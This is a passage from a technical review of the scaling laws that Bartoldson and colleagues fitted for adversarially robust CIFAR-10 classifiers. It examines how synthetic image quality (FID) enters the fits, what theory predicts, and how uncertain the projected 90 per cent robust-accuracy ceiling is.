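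| Hoffmann and colleagues | Best model size at nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Three-term formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Approach 3 uses a more complicated formula for image quality. In both studies, the methods imply that model size and dataset size should grow at similar rates.

That agreement covers only how to divide a compute budget. As the budget grows, the loss above the floor falls more slowly for the robust fit than for language models. Along the compute-optimal path, this loss is proportional to compute raised to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is $-0.117$ for the robust fit, so halving it takes about 370 times the compute. For language models, a corrected version of the Chinchilla fit gives a power of $-0.178$, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

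*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the fit by reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published plot and fitting the three-term formula again. The new floor was 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the new $a$ was 0.51 instead of 0.45. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at the best split, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20 and their other two methods supported 20. The new fit also gives about 20. The discrepancy came partly from rounding and partly from the original optimiser stopping too early. It averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made further improvements look negligible.

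Bartoldson and colleagues say they largely followed the fitting procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues, so their optimiser could also have stopped early. The fitted exponents of 0.24 and 0.23 are close to the initial value of 0.25, and the logarithms of $A$ and $B$, 1.90 and 2.29, are close to the initial value of 2. These similarities hint at an early stop but could easily be a coincidence. In Approach 3, three of the eight published values exactly equal initial values, which is harder to explain if the optimiser ran to the end. An early stop would probably not make predictions much worse within the grid, where the curves match the measurements well. It could do more damage to the estimate of the floor, which moved noticeably when Besiroglu and colleagues redid the Chinchilla fit.

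### New models at the recommended sizes

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model named Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much data, and it did better on nearly every task. Bartoldson and colleagues ran the same kind of test. They report three main results:

- **The same compute as the earlier record.** A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters reached 71.59 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69 for the earlier record model, which is over three times as large. The budget allows about 340 million images at this size. Clean accuracy was 93.11 per cent.
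- **Synthetic images only.** A model that saw 300 million synthetic images, each of them once, reached 71.7 per cent, with 93.27 per cent clean accuracy. Earlier record models had all needed real photographs.
- **A larger budget.** A WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters reached 73.71 per cent after training on 500 million images. This took $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, about seven times the earlier record's compute and six times that of the largest run in the grid.

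They also matched the earlier record's accuracy with 20 per cent less compute, close to the 23 per cent that the published parameters imply.

The first result is the best test of the law's recommendation, and a fairly demanding one, because the fit excluded models this small with this many images. The result also beats the 71.07 per cent that *Robust Principles* (2023) reached by modifying the architecture of WideResNet-70-16. At the same budget, larger models were less accurate, as the law predicts.

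But the split between parameters and images probably explains only part of the gain. In the table above, the predicted loss falls by 0.005 when the model shrinks from 267 to 79 million parameters. That corresponds to about 0.4 points of accuracy, whereas the measured gain was 0.9 points. The new model also had the advantage of training on synthetic images from three of the best generators, and it saw most of those images only once, while the earlier record model reused a smaller set.

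The largest model is a weaker test of the split because it has 366 million parameters, while Approach 2 gives an optimum of about 240 million for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues chose sizes between the optima from at least two approaches, and Approach 1 gives larger models. The largest model's accuracy does confirm that robustness keeps improving somewhat beyond the compute range of the grid. The three results provide little evidence about the floor of 0.48, because a law with a different floor could give nearly the same optimal sizes.

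### Why robustness might need more data

Theory offers some reasons to expect that robust models need unusually many images and parameters. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness requires more data in a simple two-class problem. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers. Each number has an average that is typically about 1 in size, with opposite signs for the two classes, and random noise with a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$. A single number is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but all $d$ together are enough, and one training example suffices to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1 per cent.

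Now suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. Schmidt and colleagues showed that about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough to keep the error under attack at 1 per cent, and that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ the expected error is close to one half for any learning algorithm. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of the class average is no larger than $\varepsilon$ in any coordinate, so the attacker can subtract all of it. The two classes then look alike to the learner, who can only guess. More training data makes some coordinates of the estimate larger than $\varepsilon$, and the attacker can no longer remove them.

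The gap depends on the type of data. In a second problem, every number is either $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier can undo the attack completely by rounding each attacked number to the nearer of these two values, so a single example is enough again. The same rounding helped on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, also describes the amount of data needed as dependent on the distribution.

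Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. It classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 47 per cent of attacked test images. A shortage of data is a natural explanation for the gap, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite this work to support training smaller models on more images.

The theorem does not predict the exponent 0.23, though. It describes how the number of examples needed for a fixed error grows with $d$, and $d$ is the same for all CIFAR-10 images. In the two-class problem, the error under attack also drops from one half to 1 per cent over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, whereas in the fitted law ten times as many images reduce the data term by only 41 per cent. If robustness simply required $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ times as many images at every level of loss, $B$ would be 2.5 times as large and $\beta$ would stay the same.

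### Why robustness might need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related result about model size. They considered a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest rate at which its output can change as the input changes, must then be at least about

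$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A robust model needs a small Lipschitz constant. Fitting the data while keeping this constant near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, although roughly $n$ are enough if the constant can be large.

The proof is a counting argument that assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. A single smooth function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore has a tiny chance, about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, of matching $n$ noisy labels. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough.

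Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with robust networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. The theorem suggests 1 to 10 million parameters if the images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways instead of 784. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The theorem is about fitting the training data, with changes to an image measured by Euclidean length, while the experiments measured test accuracy when each pixel could change by up to a fixed amount.

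The near match between the theorem and the exponents in the 2024 study is weak evidence for the theory. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of images, then $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, and the study's values are 0.48 and 0.52. But even if CIFAR-10 images varied in only 10 independent ways, the theorem would require about 10 parameters per image, while the compute-optimal models have about 0.3. These models also see each image only once and don't fit their training data in the sense that the theorem requires.

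## How the quality of synthetic training images enters the fit

The floor of 0.48 in the fitted law applies to synthetic images with an FID of zero. The law gives a floor of about 0.56 for the best images that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on, which had an FID of 1.65. The 90 per cent projection therefore depends on how FID enters the formula and on whether FID measures the aspects of image quality that matter for adversarial training.

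### Why generated images help

Synthetic images help a classifier even though the generators learn only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. Much of the benefit comes from reducing overfitting. In one run by Wang and colleagues without synthetic images, robust accuracy peaked at 54.37 per cent after about 90 of 400 epochs, then fell to 45.29 per cent by the end. With 500,000 synthetic images, it reached 62.8 per cent and stayed there.

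Common ways of varying the photographs, such as blending two of them (mixup), don't have this effect. Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images must be diverse and differ from the training set. They took 10,000 images from each source and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training photographs, the test photographs and the other images from the same source. For mixup, 90 per cent of the nearest neighbours were training photographs and 4 per cent were test photographs. For DDPM, an early diffusion model, both figures were 29 per cent, so the nearest neighbour was a photograph the model had never seen as often as one it had learned from.

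Even very poor synthetic images improve robustness a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew random, extremely blurry images from it. Replacing 20 per cent of each batch with these images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points.

Good synthetic images help much more. Before 2021, the best robust accuracy without extra real photographs was 57.14 per cent. Gowal and colleagues raised it to 66.10 per cent with DDPM images, which had an FID of 3.15. Wang and colleagues then reached 70.69 per cent with images from EDM, a later diffusion model with an FID of 1.82.

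### The seven generator settings

Bartoldson and colleagues used three generators and varied the number of sampling steps for one of them:

| Generator | Steps | FID | Use in Approach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | Left out |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | Held out for testing |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | Second stage of the fit |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | Second stage of the fit |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | Second stage of the fit |
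| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | Held out for testing |
| Discriminator Guidance (DG) | 20 | 1.65 | First stage of the fit |

PFGM++ is related to diffusion models and uses mathematics from electrostatics. DG steers a diffusion model with a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

Five of the seven settings use the same EDM model, so most of the variation in FID comes from one kind of defect, sampling in too few steps. Wang and colleagues found that EDM's FID was lowest, and so best, at 20 steps and rose slightly, to 1.88, at 40. On four A100 GPUs, generating 5 million images took 2.6 hours with 5 steps and 10.9 hours with 20. The rule of 7,822 operations per parameter and image covers training the classifier but not generating the images.

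Image quality affects how best to divide compute between model size and dataset size. For the worst images, Approach 1 gives exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for dataset size, compared with 0.56 and 0.43 for PFGM++. So with the worst images and ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as many images.

### The quality terms in Approach 2

Approach 2 replaces the constants $E$ and $B$ of the three-term law with functions of FID. In simplified form they are

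$$E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.16,\quad \zeta = -0.28$$

For the best generator, $1+\text{FID}$ is 2.65, so the floor rises from 0.48 by a factor of $2.65^{0.16}$, to about 0.56, and the data constant falls to $2.65^{-0.28}$ times its value. The higher floor lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy from about 90 to about 84 per cent.

Because $\zeta$ is negative, a larger dataset helps less when the images are poorer. Going from 5 million to 100 million images lowers the predicted loss by 0.14 at an FID of zero, by 0.11 at 1.65 and by 0.08 at 6.79. The negative $\zeta$ also means that, below roughly 2 million images, the formula predicts a lower loss for images with an FID of 1.65 than for perfect images. This doesn't affect the fit, since the smallest dataset in the grid had 5 million images, but it suggests that the formula is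 only a convenient description of a limited range.

Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the DG runs. They then kept these five values fixed and fitted $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ to the runs with 7, 10 and 20 EDM steps. The fitted law also predicted the losses well for the two held-out settings, PFGM++ and six-step EDM. PFGM++ is a mild test because its FID lies between those of two settings used in the fit. The six-step EDM images are a harder test, since their FID is about twice the highest value used in the fit.

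The first stage can't separate $E$ from $\epsilon$, because all the DG runs have the same FID and so determine only the product $E \times 2.65^{\epsilon}$. The paper doesn't give the values of $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ at this stage. If the first stage ignored quality, 0.48 would be the floor for DG images, not for perfect ones.

The earlier record model, trained mostly on synthetic images with an FID of 1.82, provides a rough check. The law predicts a loss of 0.74 for it with the quality terms and 0.69 without them. The model's measured accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.72 by the study's own conversion, which is somewhat closer to the first prediction and supports reading 0.48 as the floor for perfect images. On that reading, the training runs directly support only the 0.56 figure, and the 0.48 is extrapolated from the quality formula.

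### The quality bottleneck in Approach 3

Approach 2 fits poorly when the data include the five-step EDM images. Its data term shrinks with the same exponent for every generator, and FID changes only the size of this term and the loss floor. With very poor images, the loss stops improving early because the network overfits to data that differ from real photographs. A single power law can't fit both this early plateau and the steady improvement with good images.

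Approach 3 therefore puts a limit on what additional images can do. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws for language models used a similar formula to describe how a small dataset limits the benefit of a larger model. Bartoldson and colleagues adapted it so that poor quality limits the benefit of a larger dataset:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E + \epsilon\,\ln(1+\text{FID})$$

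The fitted values are $A = 6.0$, $B = 7000$, $E = 0.52$, $Q = 0.007$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $\beta = 0.22$, $\kappa = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.04$. As long as $B/D$ is much larger than the FID term, the loss falls with $D$ much as in Approach 2. Once $B/D$ is smaller than the FID term, adding images hardly helps, and the bracket levels off at $(Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa}$.

The second column of the next table shows the dataset size at which the two terms in the bracket are equal. The other columns show the loss with an infinitely large model and infinitely many images. The values for Approach 3 are rough because the published $\kappa$ and $Q$ have only one digit.

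| FID | Images at which quality becomes the main limit | Floor, Approach 2 | Floor, Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.54 | 0.3 million | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 14.26 | 4 million | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 6.79 | 28 million | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 2.48 | 440 million | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 1.65 | 1.3 billion | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0 | none | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With the worst images, the loss levels off at a dataset size well below the smallest in the grid. Approach 3 predicts that going from 5 million to 30 million of these images lowers the loss by only 0.005. Approach 2, with its published parameters, predicts a drop of 0.035 and underestimates the losses by roughly 0.15. Approach 3 fits the runs from all seven settings with one set of parameters, though it needs eight.

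The two approaches differ more for existing generators than the paper's comparison suggests. For PFGM++, the paper lists a floor of 0.56 under Approach 2 and 0.55 under Approach 3. But the 0.55 includes only the last two terms of the formula. The bracket adds about 0.07 regardless of the number of images, so the floor under Approach 3 is actually about 0.63. With today's images, the limit on robust accuracy is therefore about 5 points lower under Approach 3 than under Approach 2.

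The bottleneck also affects the best split of a compute budget. Under Approach 3, model size and dataset size should grow at similar rates when the budget is small, but most additional compute should go to larger models when it is very large, since more images of the same quality would add little.

### What an FID of zero assumes

An FID of zero represents an unlimited supply of new images from the same distribution as the CIFAR-10 photographs. No run came near an FID of zero. The formula in Approach 2 uses the logarithm of $1+\text{FID}$, and on that scale the gap between 1.65 and zero is nearly as wide as the whole range used to fit $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$. The harder of the two held-out tests went in the opposite direction, towards worse images.

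The 1 in $1+\text{FID}$ matters a great deal, and no theory requires it. The table compares the published formula with four alternatives that have the same floors at FIDs of 1.82 and 6.79, the ends of the range used in the second stage.

| Floor depends on | Floor at FID 1.65 | Floor at FID 2.48 | Floor at FID 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power of 1 + FID (published) | 0.561 | 0.586 | 0.48 |
| A power of 0.5 + FID | 0.561 | 0.587 | 0.46 |
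| A power of 2 + FID | 0.562 | 0.585 | 0.50 |
| A power of FID alone | 0.560 | 0.589 | 0 |
| FID, in a straight line | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.53 |

The alternative formulas differ from the published one by at most 0.006 at the FIDs of 1.65 and 2.48, but at an FID of zero their floors range from 0 to 0.53. A floor of zero isn't plausible, but the data on image quality can't rule it out.

Wang and colleagues calculated FID by comparing 50,000 generated images with the training photographs. Even a new set of 50,000 real photographs would score above zero, because two finite samples never have exactly the same statistics. If they scored 0.5, for example, the floor for ideal data under Approach 2 would be 0.51 instead of 0.48.

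Gowal and colleagues' theory raises a more basic doubt about whether poor image quality affects the floor at all. They proved that a model with infinite capacity can become as robust from generated images as from real ones if the labels are correct, the generator produces no images that are already adversarial, and every realistic image has some chance of appearing. The images don't have to appear with the right frequencies, so their FID could be well above zero. If a generator met these conditions, its floor would be the same as for perfect images, and poor quality would only slow progress towards it.

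They tested this by using images from BigGAN, an older generator, as the real data. The training set was 99 per cent blurry random images and 1 per cent BigGAN images. When the 1 per cent included all ten classes, a WideResNet-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a much smaller network. Larger models benefited far more from the few good images. Neither Approach 2 nor Approach 3 can represent this effect, because their model-size term is the same at every FID. But the theorem assumes perfect labels and full coverage, and it is unclear how close real generators come to either.

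### How well FID predicts robustness

Wang and colleagues concluded that a lower FID leads to higher robust accuracy. This relationship broadly holds when only the generator's number of steps changes, but it is much less reliable across different kinds of generator. The next table combines results from two studies, both of which used a WideResNet-28-10, 1 million synthetic images and 400 epochs.

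| Study | Images | FID | Robust accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | EDM with class labels, 20 steps | 1.82 | 63.35 |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM without class labels, 20 steps | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM with class labels, 10 steps | 2.48 | 62.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM with class labels, 5 steps | 35.54 | 57.78 |
| Gowal and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
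| Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73 |
| Gowal and colleagues | BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| Gowal and colleagues | VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51 |

StyleGAN2 has a lower FID than DDPM, but its images gave a robust accuracy 2.6 points lower, far more than the variation between repeated runs. Five-step EDM images have more than twice the FID of BigGAN images but gave a better result, although differences between the studies' recipes may explain part of this. Two generators with the same FID can therefore produce classifiers whose robustness differs by several points. All three generators in the 2024 study are diffusion models or close relatives, so the fitted quality terms may not apply to other kinds of generators.

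FID is also computed without labels. Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM images with an ordinary classifier that was 95.68 per cent accurate. When they labelled the same images with one that was 74.47 per cent accurate, the FID was unchanged but robust accuracy fell from 60.73 to 58.15 per cent. Labels may also explain why EDM did better with class labels at 10 steps than without them at 20. With class labels, the generator makes each image for a chosen class, whereas without them a classifier has to predict the class afterwards.

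A generator that copied the training photographs would have a perfect FID and add nothing. Mixup comes fairly close to this. Its images have an FID of 7.71, better than BigGAN's, but mixup does not improve robust accuracy beyond what ordinary cropping and flipping achieve. StyleGAN2 may have a mild form of the same problem, since its images were slightly closer to training photographs than to test photographs.

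Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, also found that FID fails to predict which generator will help most. They proposed a different measure, based on how far the generated images of each class would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. They defined a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest one it misclassifies, and proved that this differs between generated and real images by at most the average move. This is because moving an image changes its distance to the nearest misclassified image by no more than the distance moved.

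This average move is hard to calculate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues estimated it with a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. The ordinary accuracy of such a network is useless as a measure, because even a four-layer network was nearly 100 per cent accurate for every generator. They instead let an attacker change the images and measured how quickly accuracy fell as the allowed changes grew. A quick fall means that the real and generated images are close together. They report that this measure, called ARC, ranked the generators correctly. A scaling law could use ARC in place of FID, which might change the law's floor for perfect data.

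### Selecting images and using the generator in other ways

Sehwag and colleagues also used their network to score individual images and found that choosing the most realistic ones gave better results than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues used a simpler filter for their sets of 1 million images, generating 5 million and keeping the 20 per cent that a classifier labelled most confidently. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used a random sample of the same 5 million to avoid bias from the classifier, a reasonable concern because a confidence filter favours easy images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) tested four selection rules and also steered the generator with an additional loss. With 1 million images it reports 59.74 per cent, below the 60.73 that Gowal and colleagues got without such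 guidance, though it used an unofficial version of Gowal and colleagues' code.

The generator can also help without producing better images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used the internal activations of the EDM model that had made their training images. They added a little noise to each training image, passed it through the frozen diffusion model and recorded the activations in the middle of the network. The classifier received the attacked version of the same image. An additional loss term pushed the classifier's features towards the recorded activations, with a small network translating between the two.

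This improved robust accuracy in every CIFAR-10 comparison, and most clearly where synthetic data was scarce:

| Network | Synthetic images | Without the additional term (per cent) | With it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.41 | 67.68 |
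| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.03 |

ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into small patches and learns how they relate to each other. On CIFAR-10, the method made training only about 4 per cent slower. The improvement seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate images. When Huang and colleagues instead took the activations from a similar network that had only learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with 1 million synthetic images fell to 62.62 per cent, below the 63.35 per cent achieved without any additional term.

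In each comparison that used synthetic images, both models trained on images of the same quality, so the 2024 formulas can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason synthetic data helps. They cite evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real photographs, and they found that classifiers trained on diffusion images needed only 11 independent features to keep their clean accuracy, instead of 14. They offer this explanation only as a direction for further research. If it is right, a generator with a lower FID could improve robustness by less than either approach predicts.

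## How the 90 per cent ceiling is calculated, and how firmly the data fix it

The fitted laws predict robust loss, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert into robust accuracy with a straight line. This turns the loss floor of 0.48 into an accuracy ceiling of 89.8 per cent, or about 90 per cent. But the runs used to fit that line reached only about 71 per cent. Changes to the formulas that would barely affect the predictions for those runs can move the ceiling to anywhere between about 86 and 96 per cent.

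### From loss to accuracy

To get the line, Bartoldson and colleagues used the models trained on images from their best generator. They took each model's loss and accuracy at the point in training where its loss was lowest, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$$

The line has an $R^2$ of 0.98. Each 0.01 reduction in loss adds about 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. At the loss floor of 0.48, the formula gives an accuracy of $1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48 = 0.898$.

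Both the loss and the accuracy are measured on test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD. Each step is chosen to increase the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the network's raw score for the right class with its highest score for any other class. The attack is therefore designed to cause misclassification rather than to increase the TRADES loss directly, although the scaling laws predict the TRADES loss. Accuracy under this attack is about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses. If this gap stays the same at higher accuracies, a ceiling of 89.8 per cent under PGD means about 89 per cent on the leaderboard.

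### A check on the largest model

The best model in the study is a useful test because it lies outside the grid of runs used for the fits. It is a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images. With an FID of 1.65, the published parameters of Approach 2 give this prediction:

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Loss | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for perfect images | $0.48$ | 0.480 | – |
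| Imperfect images | $0.48 \times (2.65^{0.16} - 1)$ | 0.081 | 6.1 |
| Limited model size | $6.69 / N^{0.24}$ | 0.059 | 4.4 |
| Limited data | $7.53 / D^{0.23}$ | 0.075 | 5.6 |
| Total | | 0.695 | 16.1 |

The line converts a loss of 0.695 into a predicted accuracy of 73.6 per cent under PGD. The model's actual accuracy under PGD is probably about 74.7 per cent, so the prediction is about one point too low. The model's score of 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack is closer to the prediction, but it measures accuracy under a different attack. For the model with 79 million parameters that beat the earlier record, the law predicts 71.2 per cent, and the actual accuracy under PGD is probably about 72.6 per cent.

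Errors of this size have several possible causes. Both models trained on one real photograph for every seven synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues say could make the data slightly better than an FID of 1.65 implies. On the other hand, the larger model saw only 300 million different synthetic images, most of them twice. If repeated images added nothing, the prediction would fall to 72.9 per cent. Rounding in the published parameters could also move the prediction by up to about 1.7 points. The law was therefore accurate to within a point or two at about six times the compute of the largest run in the grid, and the closer match with the AutoAttack score is a coincidence.

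### Five ceilings from the same study

The ceiling depends on which fit and which images go into the calculation. All the figures in this table are arithmetic from the published parameters:

| Fit | Images | Loss floor | Ceiling (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 2 | Perfect (FID of 0) | 0.48 | 89.8 |
| Approach 2 with the excluded runs restored | Perfect (FID of 0) | 0.49 | 89.0 |
| Approach 3 | Perfect (FID of 0) | 0.52 | 86.8 |
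| Approach 2 | Best available (FID of 1.65) | 0.56 | about 84 |
| Approach 3 | Best available (FID of 1.65) | 0.63 | about 79 |

The well-known figure of 90 per cent, in the first row, is the highest of the five and assumes an unlimited supply of images that no existing generator can produce. It is also the closest to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human accuracy on attacked images, 90.46 per cent. The last two rows are more relevant to someone who plans to train larger models on today's images. They put the ceiling only about 4 to 9 points above the best model's accuracy under PGD.

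### The straight line beyond the data

Under the fitted law, the runs used for the conversion have losses between about 0.94 and 0.73, corresponding to accuracies between 56 and 71 per cent. Reaching the loss floor of 0.48 means extending the line by another 0.25, which is more than the range of about 0.21 that the data cover.

The relationship between accuracy and loss can't stay linear at all losses, because the line reaches 100 per cent accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and would give 126 per cent at a loss of zero. It is unclear whether the relationship starts to depart from the line above or below a loss of 0.48. The next table compares the line with two other curves that agree with it at losses of 0.94 and 0.73. In one, the error rate follows a power law in the loss. In the other, accuracy grows by a constant factor each time the loss falls by a fixed amount.

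| Conversion | Accuracy at a loss of 0.83 (per cent) | At 0.695 | At 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (published) | 63.5 | 73.6 | 89.8 |
| Error rate as a power of the loss | 63.9 | 73.4 | 85.9 |
| Accuracy as an exponential of the loss | 63.1 | 74.1 | 95.7 |

Over the range of the data, both alternatives stay within half a point of the straight line. With an $R^2$ of 0.98, individual models can lie roughly that far from the line, so none of the three curves clearly fits better than the others, even though their ceilings span almost 10 points.

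Neither alternative is obviously better than the line. The exponential passes 100 per cent at a loss of 0.44, which counts against it. The power law stays below 100 per cent until the loss is zero, which is probably too pessimistic, because a model can classify every image correctly without being completely confident. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a loss can change smoothly while a measure with a threshold changes abruptly. Accuracy is such a measure, since each image counts as either right or wrong.

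The robust loss also adds together a term for clean images and a term for the attack, which has a weight of 5. A loss of 0.48 could be 0.28 from clean images plus $5 \times 0.04$ from the attack, or 0.13 plus $5 \times 0.07$, and these combinations need not give the same robust accuracy. The models used to fit the line were trained in much the same way, apart from batch size and learning rate, so the two terms probably changed together fairly regularly, but it is unclear whether they would keep doing so at much lower losses.

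### How loosely the runs determine the floor

Even with a perfect conversion, the ceiling would depend on the estimated floor, the loss at which the curve levels off. Among the runs on the best generator's images, the loss above this floor falls from about 0.37 in the worst run to 0.17 in the best. That is only a little more than a halving, so the floor is extrapolated from a short stretch of the curve.

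A calculation with the data term shows how much freedom this leaves. The published exponent is 0.23. Suppose it is really 0.15 or 0.31, and choose $B$ and the floor so that the predictions for 5 million and 100 million images stay the same. The results are:

| Data exponent | Largest change in predicted loss within the grid | Prediction for WideResNet-94-16 (per cent) | Ceiling, best available images | Ceiling, perfect images |
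|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.003 | 74.2 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.23 (published) | – | 73.6 | 84 | 90 |
| 0.31 | 0.003 | 73.2 | 81 | 87 |

The last column assumes that the quality formula raises the floor by the same percentage in each case. A change of 0.003 in the loss corresponds to about 0.2 points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points between repeated runs, so it would be hard to distinguish the three laws with only a handful of runs. With 28 runs, some of the noise averages out, and a careful analysis might favour one exponent. But the runs on up to 10 million images used smaller batches and a higher learning rate than those on 30 million or more, which could easily distort the curve by 0.003.

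The WideResNet-94-16's accuracy under PGD was probably about 74.7 per cent, which, if anything, favours the smallest exponent and the highest ceiling. But the real photographs in its training data could account for a difference this small.

Fitted floors are a known weak point of scaling laws. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared several independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimated floors varied wildly from one sample of runs to another. The paper concludes that such estimates aren't reliable until the curve begins to level off. The robustness grid covers a wider range of model sizes, a factor of about 53 instead of 8.5, but has far fewer runs.

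*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an error in the floor can also distort the fitted exponents. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that even when the floor is known, the effect of uncertainty about the exponent on a forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data. Estimating the floor adds further uncertainty, and a change in the training method or the data can alter the curve itself.

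### The excluded small models

Bartoldson and colleagues left 12 runs out of the main fit, all of them for small models whose losses the formula underestimated. Restoring these runs raises the floor by 0.01 and lowers the ceiling by 0.8 points, so this choice seems to matter much less than the conversion or the data exponent.

However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fitting method limits the influence of runs that don't match the formula. It uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. The threshold here is about 0.1 per cent of the loss, and almost any noticeable mismatch exceeds it. The 12 restored runs therefore can't shift the curve as much as they would in an ordinary least-squares fit.

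The mismatch also suggests that the formula is incomplete. Under Approach 2's formula, going from 10 million to 100 million images lowers the loss by the same amount for every network, whether it has 6 million or 316 million parameters, but the smallest networks gain less. A formula that let the benefit of data depend on model size might fit all 40 runs, but nobody knows what floor it would give. Bartoldson and colleagues say such a formula is possible, but they chose to describe only networks that are not far too small for their data, which is the usual situation in adversarial training.

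The same three-term formula had a similar problem with language models. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with unusually high losses from their main fit. The models in those runs had the opposite imbalance, with the fewest training tokens per parameter. The formula seems to work best when model size and dataset size are reasonably balanced. This gives some reason to trust the ceiling, which describes what happens when both grow together.

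### The missing confidence intervals

Bartoldson and colleagues give no confidence interval for the floor, the exponents or the ceiling. This is common. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods for estimating scaling laws produce only a single best estimate. Without an interval, a reader can't tell whether the plausible range around the 89.8 per cent ceiling is 89 to 91 or 80 to 100.

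An interval can be calculated with a bootstrap, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for the Chinchilla law. This method treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs researchers might have made. From their 240 runs, they drew 240 at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the law. They did this 4,000 times and measured how much the fitted values varied.

| Value in the Chinchilla law | Original estimate | New estimate | Standard error of the new estimate |
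|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Floor $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original floor is about four standard errors from the new one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet when Besiroglu and colleagues used the original parameters without rounding, the original curve's plotted errors no longer looked strikingly different from those of the new fit, and only a statistical test showed the problem clearly. So the plots in which Bartoldson and colleagues' curves closely follow the measured losses are good evidence for predictions near the data, but little evidence that the floor is right.

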